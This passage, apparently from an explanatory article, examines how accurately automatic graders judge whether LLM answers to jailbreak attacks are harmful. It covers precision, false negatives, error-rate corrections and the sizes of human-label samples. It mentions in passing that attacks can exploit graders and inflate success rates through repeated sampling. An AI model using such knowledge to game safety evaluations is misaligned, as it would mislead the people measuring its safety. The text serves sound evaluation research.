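For the main comparison, the team selected 2,746 answers so that half were harmful in every combination of model and attack, which means guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Three of the four graders had overall accuracies of 51, 54 and 59 per cent. The HarmBench grader's accuracy ranged from 45 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests to 58 per cent on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

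The study also reports AUROC to check whether badly placed thresholds caused the errors. AUROC measures how often a grader ranks a harmful answer above a harmless one. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, which is too low for any choice of threshold to make the grader reliable.

Combining the graders didn't help much either. The researchers measured agreement with a concordance score, defined as one minus the entropy of the graders' votes. With four graders, the score is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for a vote of three to one and 0 for a tie. On several requests the graders were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. Their average scores also had no clear correlation with the human ratings. As with the juries on restyled answers, voting did not correct the mistakes that the graders shared.

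### Why these answers were hard to grade

People labelled only answers that another grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged with a score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers did this to save money. Most attack attempts fail, and one method makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so people would otherwise have spent nearly all their time reading refusals.

Of the flagged answers, 1,437 (22 per cent) were harmful and 5,205 (78 per cent) were harmless, although the paper swaps the two percentages. One grader had therefore misclassified every harmless answer in the study, and many of these answers are probably hard for other graders to classify too.

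An invented example shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose that a test produces 1,000 answers and StrongREJECT flags 100 of them. A second grader makes many of the same mistakes, but handles ordinary refusals well:

| Answers | Number | Second grader correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by StrongREJECT, harmful | 22 | 20 |
| Flagged by StrongREJECT, harmless | 78 | 16 |
| Not flagged, harmless | 900 | 882 |
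| All | 1,000 | 918 |

The second grader is right on 92 per cent of all the answers. On a sample of flagged answers, balanced between harmful and harmless, it is right on only 56 per cent, because it grades 91 per cent of the harmful answers correctly but only 21 per cent of the harmless ones. A grader can therefore score near chance in the study and still be much more accurate in an ordinary test.

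The example assumes that StrongREJECT missed no harmful answers. In the study, nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT didn't flag, so its false negative rate is unknown, and the true attack success rates could be higher than the flagged answers indicate.

The selection also affects what the study can show about attacks. Human ratings of harm stayed flat as the attacks progressed. The later stages might only exploit the grader, but the researchers point out that the filter probably removed most refusals from the early stages, so harm was already fairly high at the start.

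Even so, the flagged answers matter because the reported success rate is calculated from their number. A precision of 0.22 means nearly four out of five apparent successes in this sample were false. But the sample pools many models and attacks in unequal numbers, so 0.22 isn't the precision of any particular test.

### Audits with better results

Two of the same graders did much better on answers that no grader had preselected. Before Eiras and colleagues restyled the answers in their balanced set, Llama Guard 3 graded 92 per cent of them correctly and the HarmBench grader 83 per cent.

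Tests that changed the wording of requests also found that automatic graders agreed closely with people. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) compared automatic labels with a human annotator's for GPT-4.1 mini's answers in tests of 100, 200 and 300 items. The labels matched on 96, 94 and 93 per cent of items respectively, and the attack success rates differed by at most 2.7 percentage points. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person labelled 185 answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. The grader and the person had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 on whether an answer complied unsafely, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

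Both checks used the studies' own answers, so they measured the errors that affected the reported results. Their results don't contradict the Coin Flip study, because a reworded request usually gets an ordinary refusal or an ordinary helpful answer.

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven graders on Chinese answers, not only flagged ones, and included answers to disguised requests. No grader had both the lowest false negative rate and the lowest false positive rate. All seven missed more unsafe answers when the disguise was an acrostic, which supports the claim that error rates depend on the attack. However, the reference labels came mainly from agreement among language models, and experts checked only samples, so a grader that shares those models' mistakes would appear more accurate than it is.

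### Precision when harm is rare

A grader's precision can fall without any change in the grader or in the style of the answers. Suppose that it has a false negative rate and a false positive rate of 10 per cent each:

| Answers that are truly harmful | Answers labelled harmful | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 5% | 14% | 0.32 |
| 1% | 11% | 0.08 |

When harmful answers are rare, a grader that wrongly flags even a small share of the harmless ones can produce more false positives than true positives. An attack that makes thousands of mostly failed attempts will therefore have low precision, meaning that few of its flagged answers are actually harmful, even if it does nothing to confuse the grader.

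Such attacks also benefit from the usual way of counting success. A tester often counts a request as broken if the grader flags at least one of the answers to it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise an earlier comparison in which one attack had a success rate of 89 per cent and another 31 per cent. The first attack had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts is

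$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent and 392 attempts, this is 98 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to false positives. If a model never gave a harmful answer but the grader had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each one, the attack would still appear to break 98 per cent of the requests.

### Multiplying by precision

The Coin Flip study corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the grader's precision. If a tester reports a rate of 80 per cent and people find that a quarter of the flagged answers are harmful, the corrected rate is 20 per cent. In one of the study's comparisons, the correction moved the attack with the most sampling from first place to last.

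This works when each request has one answer. When a request has several flagged answers, the attack succeeded if any of them is harmful. With a precision of 0.22 and independent errors, the chance of that rises quickly:

| Flagged answers to one request | Chance that at least one is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 92% |

If every request had ten flagged answers, multiplying by precision would give a success rate of 22 per cent when the true rate was about 92. The attack that dropped to last place is the kind that produces many flagged answers per request, so this correction may greatly understate its success rate. The researchers show that a real success becomes more likely as the number of flagged answers rises, and they advise testers to collect several for each request.

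But the independence assumption can fail badly. Suppose all ten flagged answers are harmful for 22 per cent of requests and none are harmful for the rest. Precision is still 0.22, but the true success rate is only 22 per cent. The study found that grader accuracy differed considerably between requests, so some clustering seems likely. Given the precision alone, the true success rate could be anywhere from 22 to 92 per cent.

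*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) applies the correction to each request separately. With $\hat p$ for the estimated precision, $B$ for the number of requests and $K_z$ for the number of flagged answers to request $z$, the corrected success rate is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{z=1}^{B}\Big[1-(1-\hat p)^{K_z}\Big]$$

According to its statistical appendix, this formula tends to give too low a result when $\hat p$ is an estimate. For example, suppose the true precision is 0.2 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. With ten flagged answers, the formula gives 65 or 97 per cent, an average of 81, while the true figure is 89. The result still isn't a guaranteed lower bound, according to the appendix, because precision may differ between requests and errors may be correlated.

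A tester can avoid these assumptions by having people read the flagged answers to each request until they find a harmful one. If the grader's precision is 0.22 and its errors are independent, they will read between four and five answers per request on average, provided enough are flagged. For one combination of attack and model in the same appendix, the grader flagged only 65 answers, and people labelled them all.

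### Harmful answers the grader missed

Multiplying by precision removes false positives but ignores false negatives. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders on 596 answers from the HarmBench developers' validation set. The published figures imply that people found 45 per cent of these answers harmful. The last two columns of this table follow from the same figures:

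| Grader | Precision | False negative rate | Labelled harmful | After multiplying by precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench grader | 0.84 | 0.03 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.35 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.94 | 3% | 3% |

The correction works well for the HarmBench grader. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision of the four but misses five out of six harmful answers, so the correction leaves its result far too low. Gao makes the same point about graders with high false negative rates. The three general-purpose models are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so larger models with tuned instructions could do much better. The HarmBench grader's developers, by contrast, had already used these labels to build it.

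To account for missed answers, people need to read some that the grader didn't flag. If $r$ is the share of answers flagged and $m$ is the share of unflagged answers that are harmful, the true share is

$$s = r \times \text{precision} + (1-r)\,m$$

Suppose the grader flags 10 per cent of answers with a precision of 0.22, and 1 per cent of the unflagged answers are harmful. The flagged answers contribute 2.2 percentage points and the unflagged answers 0.9, so the true share of harmful answers is 3.1 per cent. Multiplying the flagged share by precision alone would miss almost a third of the harmful answers.

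A miss rate this low is hard to rule out. Even if people read 300 random unflagged answers and find none harmful, about 1 per cent of all unflagged answers could still be harmful.

### Correcting with known error rates

Testers don't always want to label new answers for every test. If they already know the grader's false positive and false negative rates, they can work backwards from the reported share:

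$$\hat s = \frac{\text{reported share}-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{FNR}-\text{FPR}}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which epidemiologists introduced in 1978 for screening tests. On Eiras's original answers, the HarmBench grader missed 12 per cent of the harmful answers and labelled 22 per cent of the harmless ones harmful. If it labels 55 per cent of such answers harmful, the formula estimates that (0.55 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.22), or 50 per cent, are actually harmful.

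This method still works when the share of harmful answers changes. Suppose a tester measures a grader on a balanced set, finds that both error rates are 10 per cent, and then tests a model that gives harmful answers 5 per cent of the time. The grader labels 14 per cent of the answers harmful. The formula corrects this to 5 per cent, while multiplying 14 per cent by the precision from the balanced set, 0.90, gives about 13 per cent.

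Prediction-powered inference, a popular way of combining human and model labels, has the same weakness in its basic form. It corrects the grader's result by adding the average difference between human and grader labels in the human-labelled set. In the balanced set, the two kinds of error cancel, so this difference is zero and the result stays at 14 per cent.

But the formula requires the grader's error rates to stay the same, and in Eiras's experiment they differ between the original answers and the stories. When half of the stories are harmful, the HarmBench grader labels 39 per cent of all the stories harmful. Correcting this with the error rates for the original answers gives 26 per cent, which is further from the true 50 per cent than the uncorrected figure.

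Error rates can also differ between the models under test. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that each give harmful answers half the time. The grader is 80 per cent accurate on both, yet it reports success rates of 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other. These figures imply the following error rates, from which the corrections follow:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
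| False negative rate | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected with the other model's error rates | 27% | 73% |

Using the wrong model's error rates turns an apparent 14-point gap into a 46-point one. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an example of the problem in practice. Earlier researchers found that Claude 2.1 often refused in a way that two kinds of grader mistook for harm. This rarely happened with other models.

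The error rates also apply only to the grading instructions they were measured with. Zhang found that rewording the instructions, even while keeping their structure and framing, could change the share of answers labelled harmful by up to 20.1 percentage points. So a tester needs error rates for the same grader and instructions, on answers from the same model under the same attack. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, then combining the corrected results, which requires enough human labels for each group.

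### How many human labels this takes

Error rates estimated from a small sample are uncertain, and the correction magnifies that uncertainty because it divides by a number below one. With the HarmBench grader's error rates from Eiras's 100 original answers, a corrected result near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, no matter how many more answers the grader labels. Near 5 per cent, the margin is about 17 points, too wide to distinguish a fairly safe model from a rather unsafe one.

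Having people label 100 random answers from the test itself, without a grader, would give margins of error of about 10 and 4 points. For this grader, that simpler method is more precise in both cases.

Lee and colleagues calculated when a grader's corrected results can beat direct human labelling with the same number of human labels. If the grader's two error rates are equal, they must be below about 15 per cent. Just below that limit, the grader helps only when about half of the answers are harmful. With error rates of 5 per cent, it helps when the true harmful share is between about 6 and 94 per cent. These limits assume a large number of human labels and unlimited grader labels. In a comparison of chatbot answers, none of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough.

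A tester may only need to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test for this. The test estimates the grader's error rates from a small human-labelled set and converts the limit on true failures into a limit on flagged answers. It lowers the limit on flagged answers to allow for uncertainty in those rates, so that it rarely approves a model it should reject.

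Suppose that the limit is 10 per cent and the tester accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly approving a model at that limit. People label 200 answers, 20 of which are harmful, and the grader labels another 10,000. The table applies Feng's formula, and a similar approximation for human labels alone, to show how safe a model must be to have an even chance of passing:

| Labels used | True failure rate with an even chance of passing |
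|---|---|
| 200 human labels only | 6.5% |
| With a grader, both error rates 10% | 5.6% |
| With a grader, 5% false negatives and 2% false positives | 8.0% |
| With a grader, both error rates 10% and known exactly | 9.2% |

The less accurate grader makes the test stricter than human labels alone, even though it adds 10,000 labels. If the tester knew this grader's error rates exactly, it would be the most useful of the four options. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap. When failures are rare, the false positive rate matters most, so labelling more harmless answers helps the tester more than labelling more harmful ones.

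### Keeping or dropping the hard requests

Coin Flip also released two datasets. One of them, JudgeStressTest, contains 971 answers, 35 per cent of the balanced set, on which at most one of the four graders matched the human label. If each grader were right 55 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the figure would be about 24 per cent, so the graders share many mistakes. When three graders were all wrong, the fourth grader's accuracy fell to as low as 17 per cent.

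Developers can use the dataset to test new graders on difficult cases, but some of its labels may be wrong. If the 95 per cent agreement in the spot check means that 5 per cent of labels are wrong, the balanced set contains about 137 wrong labels. Many of these would end up in JudgeStressTest, because graders that judge such an answer correctly will disagree with its label.

ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which the graders were most accurate. The paper reports that this raises the graders' average accuracy to 70 per cent, but it gives the starting figure as 57 per cent in one place and 53 per cent in another.

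Some of the gain is probably luck. Suppose all 100 requests were equally hard and each had 27 answers, the average in the balanced set. Picking the 41 requests with the highest measured accuracy would still produce an apparent gain of about 5 points if the graders erred independently, and about 9 if they always made the same mistakes. Testing the selected requests on new answers would show how much of the gain is real.

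Dropping hard requests also changes what the benchmark measures. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of the 41 easy requests and 40 per cent of the 59 hard ones. Its true rate is 28 per cent, but a perfect grader would report 10 per cent on the easy subset. If developers train models to do well on that subset, the models could get worse on the dropped requests without any change in the score. The researchers give subtle propaganda as an example of something that may be hard to judge, but a safety test should cover it. Testers can use the easy subset for frequent automatic checks and have people label a smaller sample of answers to the hard requests.
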